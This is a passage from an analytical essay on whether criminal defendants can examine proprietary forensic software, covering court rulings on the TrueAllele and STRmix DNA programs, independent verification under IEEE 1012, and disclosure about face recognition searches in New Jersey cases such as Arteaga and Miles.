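*Pickett* is one of three cases in which courts allowed disclosure, out of 24 TrueAllele disputes surveyed by Cen and colleagues. Courts refused it in the other 21, largely regardless of the legal test for expert evidence. They refused in 12 of the 13 cases under *Frye*, all four in Georgia, two of the three in Virginia and all three in states that follow *Daubert*. The court allowed disclosure in the only federal case, *United States v. Ellis*. Although *Daubert* asks whether a method can be tested, Nebraska's Supreme Court applied it in *State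 v. Simmer* (2019) and declined to require independent testing of the code.

Cen and colleagues note that the three orders for disclosure are among the more recent rulings, and suggest that if there is any trend, it may be over time. The later record does not bear this out. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, the company's own list of these disputes, dates the first order, in Virginia, to August 2019. The orders in *Pickett* and *Ellis* followed in February 2021. After that, a Pennsylvania county court refused in October 2021, the trial judge in *Anderson* refused in 2023, and a Georgia court refused in February 2026. The survey seems to leave out *Anderson* and the last Georgia case, and adding them makes 23 refusals in 26. (The company's list leaves out *Ellis*, which it lost.)

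For about eight of the 21 cases, the company lists only an admissibility ruling that "addressed" the source code, with no separate order denying access to it. Deciding that a jury may hear evidence without the code is not quite the same as refusing a defendant's request to see it. And if the *Pickett* judges were right about how courts had borrowed from one another, the courts did not assess the question independently in all 21 cases.

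Cen and colleagues see two arguments behind the refusals. The side holding the information says that the other side has not shown a need for it, because the published method and the validation studies are sufficient. It also says that the information is a trade secret, regardless of need. Together these arguments produce the "Catch-22" that Chubbs faced. Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization of proof", in which a private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that only the evidence would supply.

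The defendants who won disclosure got around this by citing errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. But those reviewers first needed access to that software's code. A federal judge ordered New York to disclose FST's code in 2016 and, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), later lifted the protective order on it. If the findings had stayed confidential, Pickett's lawyers could not have used them.

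In principle, a defendant who can run the program might find that it gives a wrong answer, which would be a strong reason to ask for the code. Bove thought Anderson's lawyers had this opportunity. Cen and colleagues also accept that someone with enough computing power, a system's usage logs and permission to query it may learn as much as someone who can see inside it. In an example about software that screens job applicants, they expect a request for the complete source code to fail because it would add too little to what the applicant could learn by querying the system. But they object that people challenging these systems often get neither kind of access.

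### What access means in practice

Even after a court orders disclosure, the parties still have to agree on what the expert may do with the code. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics at first offered to let an expert view it on a company computer, under supervision and constant video recording. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to give them to the company afterwards. Any breach would trigger an automatic liability of $1 million. The prosecution later dropped several of these conditions, including the surrender of notes. It kept the $1 million liability, which would apply even to careless mishandling, and wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance.

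Adams did not believe any expert would accept such terms. The appeal judges compared them with a model order from the federal court for Northern California, which handles some of the most valuable patent disputes in the world. The model order has no automatic financial penalty and lets reviewers print parts of the code. The judges made clear that the terms Adams objected to were too harsh, but left the final terms to the trial judge. They suggested that the threat of contempt charges and professional discipline would be enough to enforce an order.

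Defence teams outside New Jersey faced similar terms. In two cases that The Markup described in March 2021, the defence teams could at first view the code only on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. They later won an electronic copy that they could run. In *Commonwealth of Virginia v. Clark Watson* (2020), the Circuit Court of Fairfax County amended an earlier protective order at Cybergenetics' request but still required the company to show the code to the defence lawyer and experts.

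The best account of a completed review comes from *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. Two computer scientists told the court in the *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020) that TrueAllele was "a black box" whose output could convict an innocent person. EFF, a digital rights group, also filed a brief supporting disclosure. Cybergenetics was unwilling to disclose the code. Judge Donetta Ambrose followed the reasoning in *Pickett*, decided three weeks earlier, noted that the DNA evidence was central to the case against Ellis, and ordered the company to produce the code.

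The protective order that followed had generous terms, covering the code for the version used in the case, all the other software the code depends on, the engineering documents, and the records of bugs and unexpected results from the developer's validation study. Matthews (2022), in *Litigating DNA Software Panel*, a handout for defence lawyers, describes what the experts actually received. One computer had a working copy of TrueAllele that they could run but not look inside, and another had source code that they could read but not run. Some of the files and many of the libraries were missing, and someone had taken the rest out of their folders and put them all together. The computer used an operating system on which Cybergenetics did not normally build TrueAllele, and the experts had no instructions for building it.

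This mattered because the experts wanted to use a debugger, a standard tool for watching code as it runs, to follow Ellis's data through the program step by step. Without a version they had built themselves, they could not tell which parts of the code had handled his data. According to Matthews, one of the prosecution's experts agreed that the information provided would not reveal this. The defence also could not confirm that the working copy came from the code on the other computer, because a programmer can change code without changing the version number.

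The prosecution answered that the experts could test individual functions and run the working copy on public data from Rutgers University. It also said that letting them build a complete version would put Cybergenetics at too much risk. Matthews replied that the experts could already read the code, so building it would not expose more secrets. A test on the Rutgers data would also miss a fault that only Ellis's data triggered.

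Ellis pleaded guilty, so no appeal court reviewed the disclosure order. In *Anderson*, one of the *Ellis* experts named no specific fault in the code. Bove took that as a further sign that the "blanket demand" for all of it had no merit, and declined to authorise a "fishing expedition". Matthews's account weakens that inference considerably, because experts who cannot build a program or trace the data in question through it may well miss a fault. But the account does not rule it out, since Matthews was writing as a defence expert for defence lawyers, and Cybergenetics might describe the arrangements differently. The experts could also read a good deal of the code, and Matthews mentions no fault in what they read, although the protective order may have prevented Matthews from mentioning one.

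STRmix offers defence teams a standard licence to run its program, separate from its arrangements for viewing code. The *Evaluation Software License Agreement* (December 2024) gives a defence expert free use of the program for 60 days on one device. The expert may not reverse engineer it or otherwise try to obtain the source code, and the company can end the licence whenever it chooses.

Two other conditions do more to limit an independent check. The expert may use the software only on data from the case, and only with the settings that the laboratory established in its validation. Read literally, these conditions rule out testing the software on mixtures with known contributors, which judges and developers recommend as the alternative to inspecting the code. The expert can still rerun the evidence to see whether the answer changes, but cannot measure how often the program is wrong.

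The expert also needs the company's written approval to disclose the results to anyone outside the defence team. The clause makes no express exception for testimony in court, though a judge could presumably insist on hearing it. An expert who found a fault could not warn the lawyers in the next case, who would then have to show a need for access without knowing about the fault. The licence already bars people with a commercial interest in competing software, which addresses the developer's legitimate concern that competitors could use a free trial to study its product.

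### Finding someone to read it

Even generous access does little to help a defendant who has no expert. The STRmix licence requires the user to seek suitable expertise in probabilistic genotyping, population genetics and Bayesian statistics. Reviewing the code also requires a software engineer. Matthews advises lawyers to arrange reviews so that experts from different fields can work together without all having to travel to the same room.

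Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in American public defence about challenging forensic software, including face recognition and DNA programs. The lawyers relied heavily on outside experts and on colleagues who knew the technology to help them decide what to request in discovery, look for flaws in the results, and explain those flaws to judges and jurors, who tended to accept the software uncritically. But they had trouble finding experts who were available and willing to work with them, and their offices lacked the money to hire specialists of their own. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours per lawyer a year. A lawyer with that many clients is unlikely to spend months negotiating a protective order for one of them.

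These shortages are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, since most defendants could not use the code if they had it. They are also a reason to let the few capable reviewers share what they find, which the usual confidentiality terms prevent.

Several interviewees told Jin and Salehi that prosecutors and software companies had withdrawn the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the software closely. The study included only 17 interviews, all with people on the defence side, so it cannot establish how common this is. Prosecutors may have had ordinary reasons for withdrawing the evidence, such as cost or the strength of their other evidence. A withdrawal may help the defendant, but the software stays in use without having been examined.

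## The case for independent examination before use

An expert who reviews code for one defendant has a limited budget and must work within a protective order and a trial deadline. Developers have more time, but they have a stake in the results of their own tests. Some software engineers and defence lawyers therefore want an organisation independent of both to examine forensic software before laboratories use it on evidence.

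In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, commented on a draft NIST review that DNA software "should only be deemed reliable" on the basis of independent verification and validation under its standard IEEE 1012. *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Lerer, 2025), a defence filing in the New Jersey murder case of Paul Caneiro, quotes this comment. Lerer was arguing for a client, but the filing explains the IEEE's procedure clearly.

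### How independent verification and validation works

The procedure ideally starts before anyone writes code. The developer finds out what users need, lists those needs as requirements, and turns these into more technical specifications. Each requirement must be precise enough that whether the program meets it can be tested. In Lerer's example, a requirement that a bridge hold the weight of traffic is too vague, but a tester can check whether it holds a two-axle truck weighing 20,000 pounds.

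Engineers also analyse hazards by working out how the program might fail and what harm would follow. This analysis determines the program's integrity level, from 1 to 4. Level 4 is for software whose failure could kill people or do great social or financial damage, and it requires the most rigorous checks.

The engineers then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise that code. This exposes any requirement that nobody has tested. Testers try to break single units of code, then groups of units, and finally the whole program. When the developer later changes something, testers can use the same links to see what else the change might affect and which tests to repeat.

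The checks described so far are verification, which tests whether software meets its specification. Validation also involves checking whether the specification suits the job. A suspension bridge can match its blueprint exactly and still be the wrong design for a river where tall boats need a drawbridge. Crime laboratories use "validation" more narrowly, mostly to mean trials on samples with known contributors.

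At level 4, the testers must be independent of the developer. They cannot be the people who built the software, and the developer's managers cannot decide what they examine or control their budget. The IEEE calls its requirements minimum criteria and warns that software that meets them may still fail.

### The defence's case in *Caneiro*

In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025), prosecutors charged Caneiro with murdering a couple and their two children, whom emergency crews found dead at a house fire in Colts Neck in November 2018. A private laboratory, Bode Technology, analysed DNA from the evidence with STRmix version 2.5.11, and the state police laboratory used version 2.8.0. Caneiro's lawyers asked the trial judge, Lemieux, to exclude the results, and he heard twelve days of testimony and argument in late 2024.

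Three software engineers testified for Caneiro: Heimdahl, Adams and Paul Martin, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University. All three said that nobody had independently verified and validated STRmix. Its creators, John Buckleton and Duncan Taylor, had written it without a requirements document. Buckleton produced one for version 2.5.11 only after Adams complained in an earlier case that there was none.

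Adams found mistakes in the new document. One entry said that the number of contributors to a mixture could not be zero, which would allow a negative number. The program rejected negative numbers, so this mistake was only in the document, but Adams worried that a review process that missed something so obvious might also have missed subtler mistakes.

Martin found no tests of individual units of code in version 2.5.11, and too few in version 2.8.0. Version 2.8.0 also had a safeguard, called SafeMath, against numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. Version 2.5.11 lacked it, and Martin thought an independent examination would have caught the omission. His criticism of the omission was one of the more concrete ones at the hearing, although nobody showed that it had ever changed a result.

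The defence also questioned the testers' independence. New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR) sells STRmix and helps develop and test it. Its partner in South Australia receives royalties of about a million US dollars. ESR refused to give the defence more information about its relationship with that partner and with the contractor that writes the code.

Lerer argues that the many trials on known mixtures test the science behind STRmix but only a small part of its code. Heimdahl compared a crane for lifting boats with the software that handles the boatyard's transactions. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can also lift 10, but the software may work on most days and fail at weekends, or when an owner has a long name. A DNA program might likewise fail on a combination of inputs that no trial included.

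Some of the defence's objections concerned design choices. When alleles may be missing from a sample, STRmix uses one stand-in allele instead of working through every possibility. This saves time, partly so that the program can run on a laptop, but Lerer says it reduces accuracy somewhat. Lerer argues that defendants and judges, as well as laboratories, should have had a say in the choice, but does not claim that it was wrong. A developer would probably struggle to consult future defendants, but an independent examiner could at least report how such shortcuts affect the results.

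### The prosecution's answer

The Monmouth County Prosecutor (2025) pointed out that IEEE 1012 is voluntary and that no American rule requires DNA software to follow it. By November 2024, 89 US laboratory systems had tested STRmix themselves and were using it. Buckleton testified that its developers had compared mixtures with non-contributors more than nine billion times. Reviews of the source code, by contrast, had never found a fault in STRmix. Adams also regularly used GeneMapper, which prepares data for STRmix, without asking whether it met the IEEE standard.

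When Lemieux asked Buckleton to name STRmix's biggest weakness, Buckleton named the documentation. The prosecutors took this to mean that STRmix works and that its developers only need to get better at showing engineers that it does. But this assumes the point in dispute, because the engineers wanted the documents to find out whether the program works.

The prosecutors' better argument was the practical question of who would do the work, if not the developers and the laboratories. Buckleton said he would welcome an outside examination, but NIST had declined to verify and validate software of this kind and nobody else had offered. When ESR paid reviewers, critics said the payment compromised them. The defence suggested that ESR hire Martin's firm, which was willing, but the prosecutors expected the same complaint.

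Part of this difficulty comes from treating payment and control as the same thing. A developer could pay into a fund while a public body chose the examiner, set the scope of the work and received the report. No such body has taken on the job for DNA software in the United States, and the work would be expensive. Lerer cites estimates that verification and validation can account for up to half the cost of building a program.

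### Why the judge admitted the evidence

In March 2025 Lemieux ruled that STRmix was reliable and that both laboratories had used it reliably. Unlike Bove in *Anderson*, he accepted that both computer science and forensic DNA analysis were relevant fields. But he found nothing requiring STRmix to meet IEEE 1012, which he described as perhaps a "gold standard" to aspire to. New Jersey law required only a substantial degree of reliability.

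The defence had argued that STRmix was a safety-critical system, like software that flies an aircraft, because a wrong result could deprive someone of their liberty. Lemieux replied that when an autopilot fails, the harm may come too quickly for anyone to prevent it. A DNA result reaches a jury only through a witness, whom the defence can cross-examine. But cross-examination is a safeguard only if someone notices the error, and an inflated likelihood ratio may look no more suspicious than a correct one.

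The two sides also disagreed about what Buckleton had conceded. Lerer said Buckleton agreed that STRmix was safety-critical and claimed that it met the level 4 requirements. Lemieux understood that Buckleton was willing to treat STRmix as safety-critical, somewhere between levels 3 and 4, but did not accept that it actually was safety-critical.

Verification includes testing the code, and a program that miscalculates its own formula is unreliable however well its developers documented it. Lemieux went further than he needed to when he wrote that verification "has nothing to do with the reliable functionality of a program". He compared verification to a record that a product had passed through each station on an assembly line in the right order, and some of the defence's complaints did concern the order of work.

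His stronger evidence for STRmix's reliability came from its results. The program can write out every step of its calculations, and a scientist at California's Department of Justice had found three coding errors by working through them by hand. Lerer cites Buckleton's testimony that a single sample involves too many calculations for a person to check. Both may be true, if a person can check any step but not all of them. The state police laboratory had also used traditional methods to link DNA on a pair of jeans from Caneiro's house to one of the victims, and Bode's STRmix analysis pointed to the same person. This kind of agreement is a real check on casework, but only for samples clear enough for an analyst to interpret without the software.

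Lemieux treated the defence's own code reviews as a kind of peer review that counted in STRmix's favour. Adams had three days with version 2.5.11 and could not build a working copy. He testified that he had raised the problem with STRmix's lawyer. Lemieux did not accept this and blamed him for not seeking help in the eight months before his report. Adams declined to review version 2.8.0, saying he felt complicit in reviews too limited to be meaningful.

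Martin looked at both versions, got the help he asked for, and thought the code "quite good". But his clients had hired him to judge its general quality, and he said he was not looking for bugs. The defence conceded that neither expert had found one. Lemieux's criticism of Adams is a fair answer to the charge that ESR obstructed the review, but it does not make the review more thorough. Two partial reviews are weak evidence about whether faults remain.

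The order also shows why it matters when a program is examined. Lemieux treated the spread of STRmix, from 11 laboratory systems in 2016 to 89, as evidence that scientists accept it. Once a program is widely used, that use becomes an argument for admitting it, and a court that demanded an independent examination would cast doubt on years of earlier cases.

### What an examiner would need

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that the company behind an AI system tends to have and its challengers tend to lack: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A full examination of DNA software would need roughly the following.

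| What the examiner needs | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A working copy of the version in use | Repeating casework and trying samples with known contributors |
| The source code and everything needed to build it | Confirming that the working copy came from this code, and following data through it |
| Requirements, specifications and hazard analysis | Knowing what the program should do |
| Test records and raw validation data | Finding code and kinds of sample that nobody has tested |
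| Logs from casework | Seeing which inputs and settings analysts use |
| Version history and fault reports | Judging which earlier findings still apply |
| Computing power | Running enough comparisons to detect rare errors |
| Experts in genetics, statistics and software engineering | Making sense of the rest |

For a face search, the examiner would also need the numbers the network learned in training and a test gallery that resembles the one the police search.

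The raw data matter because a program may do well on some mixtures and badly on others. In its December 2024 final review of DNA mixture interpretation, NIST calls reliability "a matter of degree" (quoted in Lerer). It also warns against assuming that different experts will reach similar likelihood ratios for the same evidence. An outsider therefore needs results for mixtures like the one in question, not just an overall success rate.

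Some suitable data are public. Lemieux lists at least two studies by researchers unconnected with STRmix that used an open collection of DNA profiles called PROVEDIt. But Buckleton said the developers had published more than 100 million of the nine billion comparisons he mentioned, or a little over 1%.

Publishing the rest would not be enough without people to analyse it. Keith Inman, a DNA expert for the defence, did not finish assessing the data behind the state police laboratory's tests, which five or six analysts had taken two to three years to produce. He thought Bode's data would take him another six to eight months. The prosecutors used this to show how much testing STRmix had undergone, but it is equally good evidence that one defendant's expert cannot check that testing in time for a trial.

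### When one kind of access can replace another

An examiner may not need everything in the table for every question. Cen and colleagues argue that kinds of access are often interchangeable, so a company could keep its most sensitive material private and provide something else that yields the same information. If a defendant suspects that a DNA program gives high ratios to too many strangers, an examiner could settle the question without the code, using a working copy, a large set of profiles and enough computing power. If the defendant suspects that the program departs from its published formula, examining the code may be the only practical way to find out.

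Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to help judges decide such disputes before trial. It draws on the familiar legal ideas of relevance, proportionality and necessity, and on whether there is a reasonable alternative to the access requested. The legal claim provides a baseline, because what a party must prove indicates what it needs to see. A criminal defendant has no claim to prove, so the baseline would presumably come from the prosecution's duty to show that its evidence is reliable.

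A poor substitute for independent examination can leave a defendant with little basis for a challenge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a secret program that scores people's risk of reoffending, in sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he had an adequate opportunity to challenge his score because he could see it and check the information that went into it. Cen and colleagues respond that one person's inputs and score cannot show whether the program judged him on his own record or on the group it put him in. A DNA expert would face a similar limit if allowed to rerun only the evidence in the case, as the STRmix licence appears to require.

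### An examiner appointed by a court

If no public body will examine a forensic method, a court can appoint someone to do it. In *United States v. Lewis*, a federal case in Minnesota, a neutral special master wrote a 50-page report on the science behind STRmix. Lemieux relied on the report's conclusion that the program seemed to work "extremely well", at least when used as it had been in the studies under review. Much of that evidence was not independent, since the studies included work by STRmix's developers and by the FBI.

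New Jersey's Supreme Court has ordered something similar for fingerprints. French Lee was convicted of burgling a Moorestown restaurant twice in September 2018. An automated search had produced Lee's name from five prints, an examiner had confirmed the match, and no other evidence tied Lee to the burglaries. The trial judge admitted the fingerprint evidence without a hearing on its reliability, mainly because courts had accepted such evidence for a century.

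In *State v. French G. Lee*, Rabner (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the judge should have held a hearing on the reliability of the fingerprint evidence. The justices ordered a special adjudicator to hold the hearing and report on whether the evidence is reliable enough to admit and what limits, if any, its use needs. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represented the Innocence Project in the case, identifies the adjudicator in *NJ Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Reliability of Fingerprint Evidence* (2026) as Carmen Messano, a retired chief judge of the state's Appellate Division. The New Jersey Supreme Court (2026) recalled Messano to service from 1 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, or until further order.

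This arrangement would solve some of the problems in *Caneiro*. The adjudicator works for the court, outside groups may take part, and the justices' eventual ruling will guide every trial judge in the state, so the next defendant won't have to start again. Prosecutors had opposed such a hearing, calling it "costly and time-consuming" in the State of New Jersey's *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026) and saying it would only re-establish what was already known. It is costly, but one thorough hearing may well cost less than a series of partial ones.

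The order is still far from what the engineers want. Messano's task is to weigh the evidence the parties present, and the order does not provide for new tests. The dispute is about the method human examiners use to compare prints, not the software that found Lee's name. A court could give a special adjudicator a technical team and order a developer to supply the items in the table, but the justices did not do so here. Lee's convictions stand for now, but Rabner wrote that they cannot stand if the justices find the fingerprint evidence unreliable.

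## The case for limited disclosure when a match is only a lead

The DNA disputes were about numbers that prosecutors wanted to show a jury. Prosecutors seldom present the result of a face search at trial. Police use the search to get a name, and the prosecution relies on witnesses, video or other evidence that officers found once they had the name. Police chiefs and prosecutors argue that the defence in such a case needs to know only a little about the software, and will rarely need its source code.

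### Why a lead might not need an audit

A New Jersey trial judge took this view in 2022. A face search had given police the name of Francisco Arteaga, and two witnesses then picked him from photo arrays, which mix the suspect's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey's appeal opinion, *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the judge thought that the software had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" a still from the robbery video, and that the witnesses had given police their grounds for arrest. The prosecution did not plan to mention the search at trial, so there was no expert evidence for a court to test.

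Police also treat anonymous tips as leads. The caller may be mistaken or malicious, but officers can check the claim, and a jury judges only what they find. If a face search leads police to a man whose DNA is on the weapon, the DNA evidence is as strong as it would be if they had picked him at random. The argument for limited disclosure is good when the later evidence is independent of the search.

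Prosecutors made the same case to the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026). They called the search an "investigatory tool" and said an informant's information would have led police to the defendant without it. They also warned that a fixed disclosure list would not keep up with the technology. The state's association of police chiefs told the court that the software had "played only a minimal role" (NJSACOP, 2025).

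The state's Attorney General took a more moderate position, which is easier to defend. It is compatible with telling the defence which image police searched with, what matches came back and how police used them. These facts are easy to produce and likely to matter. A defendant should have to show a strong need for the software's inner workings, which are much harder to produce and less likely to be relevant.

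### How a lead shapes the evidence that follows

This argument depends on the later evidence being independent of the search, and often it is not. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, the Florida crabber, explain the problem with photo arrays in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). If the real offender is not in the gallery, the software can return only lookalikes. Police then choose fillers who resemble the lookalike, and the fillers will usually look less like the offender than the lookalike does. A witness with a fair memory of the offender will therefore tend to pick the lookalike. Police now seem to have two separate identifications, even though the software's mistake led to the witness's choice.

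Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a suspect has a one in three chance of being the robber before any witness sees his picture. Witnesses pick the real robber from an array 60% of the time, and they pick an innocent man whom police suspect for some unrelated reason 10% of the time. One witness's pick raises the chance that the suspect is the robber to 75%, and a second witness's pick raises it to 95%. But if an innocent suspect would be a lookalike, whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, the same two picks raise the chance to only 43% and then 53%. A jury that knew nothing about the search could not tell which situation it was in.

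Once police have a name, they may also stop looking for anyone else. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and two partners argued in *Miles* that face searches routinely determine the course of an investigation. The offender may be among the candidates police pass over, and evidence about those candidates gets harder to find over time.

Dillon's arrest seems to have involved both problems, though much of this account comes from his lawyers. A man approached a girl under 12 at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. After the search produced Dillon's name, a restaurant employee who had not seen the incident picked him from a photo array. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, police obtained the warrant using only that pick and the search result.

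The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, allegedly left out of the warrant application that the suspect was supposedly a regular customer, that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and that a search of licence plate records suggested Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that date. Dillon told police he had been far away, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the face match as the key evidence they used against this alibi, so by then they were no longer treating it as a lead.

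O'Connell had a "93% match" score but, according to Dillon's lawyers, no means of interpreting it. The training materials for FACES, the Florida search system, left the decision about a match to the user and set no numerical standard for image quality. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that FACES uses algorithms from Idemia, whose raw scores can run into the thousands. If FACES produced Dillon's score, someone had probably converted it to a percentage, and O'Connell would have needed to know how.

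The Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule that results from FACES were "strictly investigative leads". The lawyers object that the rule did not say how an officer must check a lead before seeking a warrant. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a false match. According to Killinger's lawyers, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

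Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array. Fifteen is a small number if police have run many thousands of searches, and nobody has published how many searches led to the right person. But it is a minimum, because defendants who never learn of a search cannot report that it was wrong. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio case, cites a *Washington Post* investigation. The newspaper obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

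### *State v. Arteaga*

On 29 November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hitting an employee with a pistol and taking $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the shop's video to a state intelligence centre, which found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there chose a still, ran a search and named Arteaga as a "possible match".

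The two witnesses who then picked Arteaga had seen the robber only briefly. The injured employee hesitated for more than two minutes. The shop's manager had not been there during the robbery but thought she had seen the same man earlier. She told detectives that his hat and different facial hair made him hard to identify. Both witnesses eventually said they were sure.

When Arteaga's lawyer learned of the search, she asked for 13 items. They fall into seven kinds.

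| Kind of information | What the defence asked for | What prosecutors supplied before the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Name, maker, version and year | Nothing |
| Its inner workings | Source code; the facial features it measures and their weights | Nothing |
| Its accuracy | Error rates and the basis for them; results in NIST's tests | Nothing |
| The probe | The original image; all edited copies and a list of the edits | The stills used in the search |
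| The results | The matched photograph with its rank or score; the scale; the candidate list with scores | The first ten candidates for each still, with scores but no scale |
| The gallery | Its size, its sources and how the police maintain it | Nothing |
| The analyst | Report and notes; name and training | A results report and a few handwritten notes |

Without the scale, Arteaga's lawyers could see whether he ranked above the next candidate, but not whether the gap was large. Many of the stills had two separate lists of candidates, which the appeal judges took as a sign that the New York police had searched more than one database or used more than one program.

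Some of the other items would probably have helped less. For instance, if the software uses a modern neural network, there may be no list of facial measurements to disclose.

In June 2023 the appeal court ordered prosecutors to supply the other 11 items, including the code. The judges accepted that the witnesses' identifications were admissible and that the reason a suspect was put in an array does not affect whether the array is fair. But they pointed out that an array built around a mistaken match leaves the witness "with no actual perpetrator to choose". Arteaga needed the information to challenge the witnesses and the investigation, and to find out whether the search had turned up other plausible suspects.

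This reasoning covers a point the trial judge missed. In New Jersey an officer generally may not tell the jury why a defendant's photograph was in an array, because the explanation might suggest police had secret evidence of guilt. The rule protects defendants, but it also means jurors may never hear that software chose the photograph. The defence can raise the matter itself, at some risk, but it can judge that risk only if it knows how good the search was.

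Prosecutors had argued that Arteaga should subpoena the New York police himself. The judges replied that the New York police had worked for the prosecution on this case, so the prosecution had to get the information. They noted that the prosecution had not claimed it was unable to get it.

That changed after the ruling. According to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors then said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. Arteaga had been in jail for nearly four years awaiting trial. He said he had been visiting relatives in New York state on the day of the robbery, but the family friend who could have confirmed it had died of COVID-19. He pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children and left jail that November.

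A plea made under those conditions is little evidence of whether the software found the right man. The ruling may have helped others more than it helped Arteaga. He told the *Monitor* that a stranger in a courthouse cell had hugged him and said he was going home because of Arteaga's case. But Tamar Lerer, who had argued the appeal, said prosecutors were still telling other defendants to subpoena the information themselves.

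### *State v. Miles*

Three years later, New Jersey's Supreme Court considered how broadly to apply *Arteaga*. Someone had shot Ahmad McPherson dead on a Jersey City street in June 2021. No camera recorded the shooting itself, and no witness has named Tybear Miles as the gunman. A bystander at the scene gave police a note saying the gunman had dreadlocks and the last name Collins.

The next day police showed an informant some video recorded about two blocks away, a few minutes before the shooting. The informant, who had not seen the shooting, recognised two men, gave their nicknames as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz", and supplied their Instagram usernames. Officer Teddy Roque ran Fat Daddy's Instagram profile picture through a face recognition system shared by police in New Jersey and New York. He wrote in his report that the search "revealed a positive match" for Miles. The informant later looked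 at Miles's mugshot and said it showed Fat Daddy.

The pages that prosecutors eventually gave the defence look less decisive. They seem to come from two searches that each returned ten candidates. Miles ranked eighth in one. In the other, five different photographs of him took the first five places and other people took the rest.

The second result is much better evidence than the first, but it is not five separate confirmations. Photographs of one man resemble each other, so if one ranks high the others probably will too, whether or not he is the person in the probe. The two lists also differ. A program given the same image and gallery twice should normally return the same list, so the police must have changed the image, the gallery or the program. The defence could not tell which. It is also unclear which search Roque meant by a "positive match".

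Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the case, objected to the word "match." He wrote that face recognition systems find similarities, and that no two photographs are identical even when they show the same face. He added that similarity scores do not measure statistical confidence in the usual sense and depend on each system's algorithm, so a defendant needs to know which program police used.

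The prosecution's claim that the search hardly mattered is stronger here than it would have been in *Arteaga*. After the search, police showed Miles's sister and former girlfriend stills from a grocery shop's video, and both recognised him. Even if the software had picked the wrong man, a sister is unlikely to mistake a lookalike for her brother. The informant had also told police how to find Fat Daddy's former girlfriend, so they might have reached Miles without the software.

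But those stills came from about 90 minutes before the shooting, when Miles was one of several men in the area. The main question is who fired the gun, and the search may have affected whom the police investigated. As far as the record shows, they used it to obtain a mugshot of Miles, not of Parkz or anyone else. In the *Respondent's Supplemental Brief* (2025), Miles's side described the software as the technology "that was used to identify him".

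The trial judge had applied *Arteaga* directly and ordered prosecutors to supply the same 13 items. According to the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Response to Amicus Brief* (2026), prosecutors had given the defence the police report, the Instagram photograph and the candidate list. They also supplied a letter from the state police, who had no record of any search in the case. The public defender's office told the justices that it was very unclear where the results came from.

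On 24 June 2026 the justices unanimously rejected a fixed checklist, but they upheld most of the order. Prosecutors must disclose the software's name, maker, version and years of development, the main measures of its performance, any public documents on its error rates, and information about the database and the operator. They must also show how police used it, including the original probe, any edited copies and the photographs that the system matched to it. Fasciale included the scale of the scores, the program's results in NIST's tests, and the analyst's report and qualifications. He expected this kind of information to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

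The ruling gives defendants more than the Attorney General had offered. Miles can now ask whether the program that ranked him eighth was poor, whether someone edited the picture between the searches, and who the seven candidates above him were. Fasciale reasoned that the answers could undermine the identifications, expose faults in the investigation or point to another suspect.

The justices reversed the order to hand over the source code and other proprietary information because the trial judge had skipped two steps, but they left Miles free to ask again. The side seeking secrecy must first show good cause, and the defendant must then meet the *Pickett* test by showing a "particularized need" for the material. Arteaga had supported his request with a detailed expert statement, but Miles had none, and his lawyer told the justices, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to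 me."

This order is sensible because it eases the "Catch-22" of the DNA cases. Miles will first learn which program police used and how well it performs. He may then find a reason to ask for more, or find that he doesn't need the code.

Limited disclosure is weakest when nobody can supply even the basic facts. Arteaga won a broader order but received nothing more. Fasciale left the remedy to the trial judge, who has not yet had to choose one. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) presents the decision as a victory for transparency but omits the reversal on source code and the open question of remedy. If police kept no record of the program or its version, a right to that information is worth little unless the judge penalizes the prosecution for the missing record.

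### *State v. Tolbert* and the judge who signs the warrant

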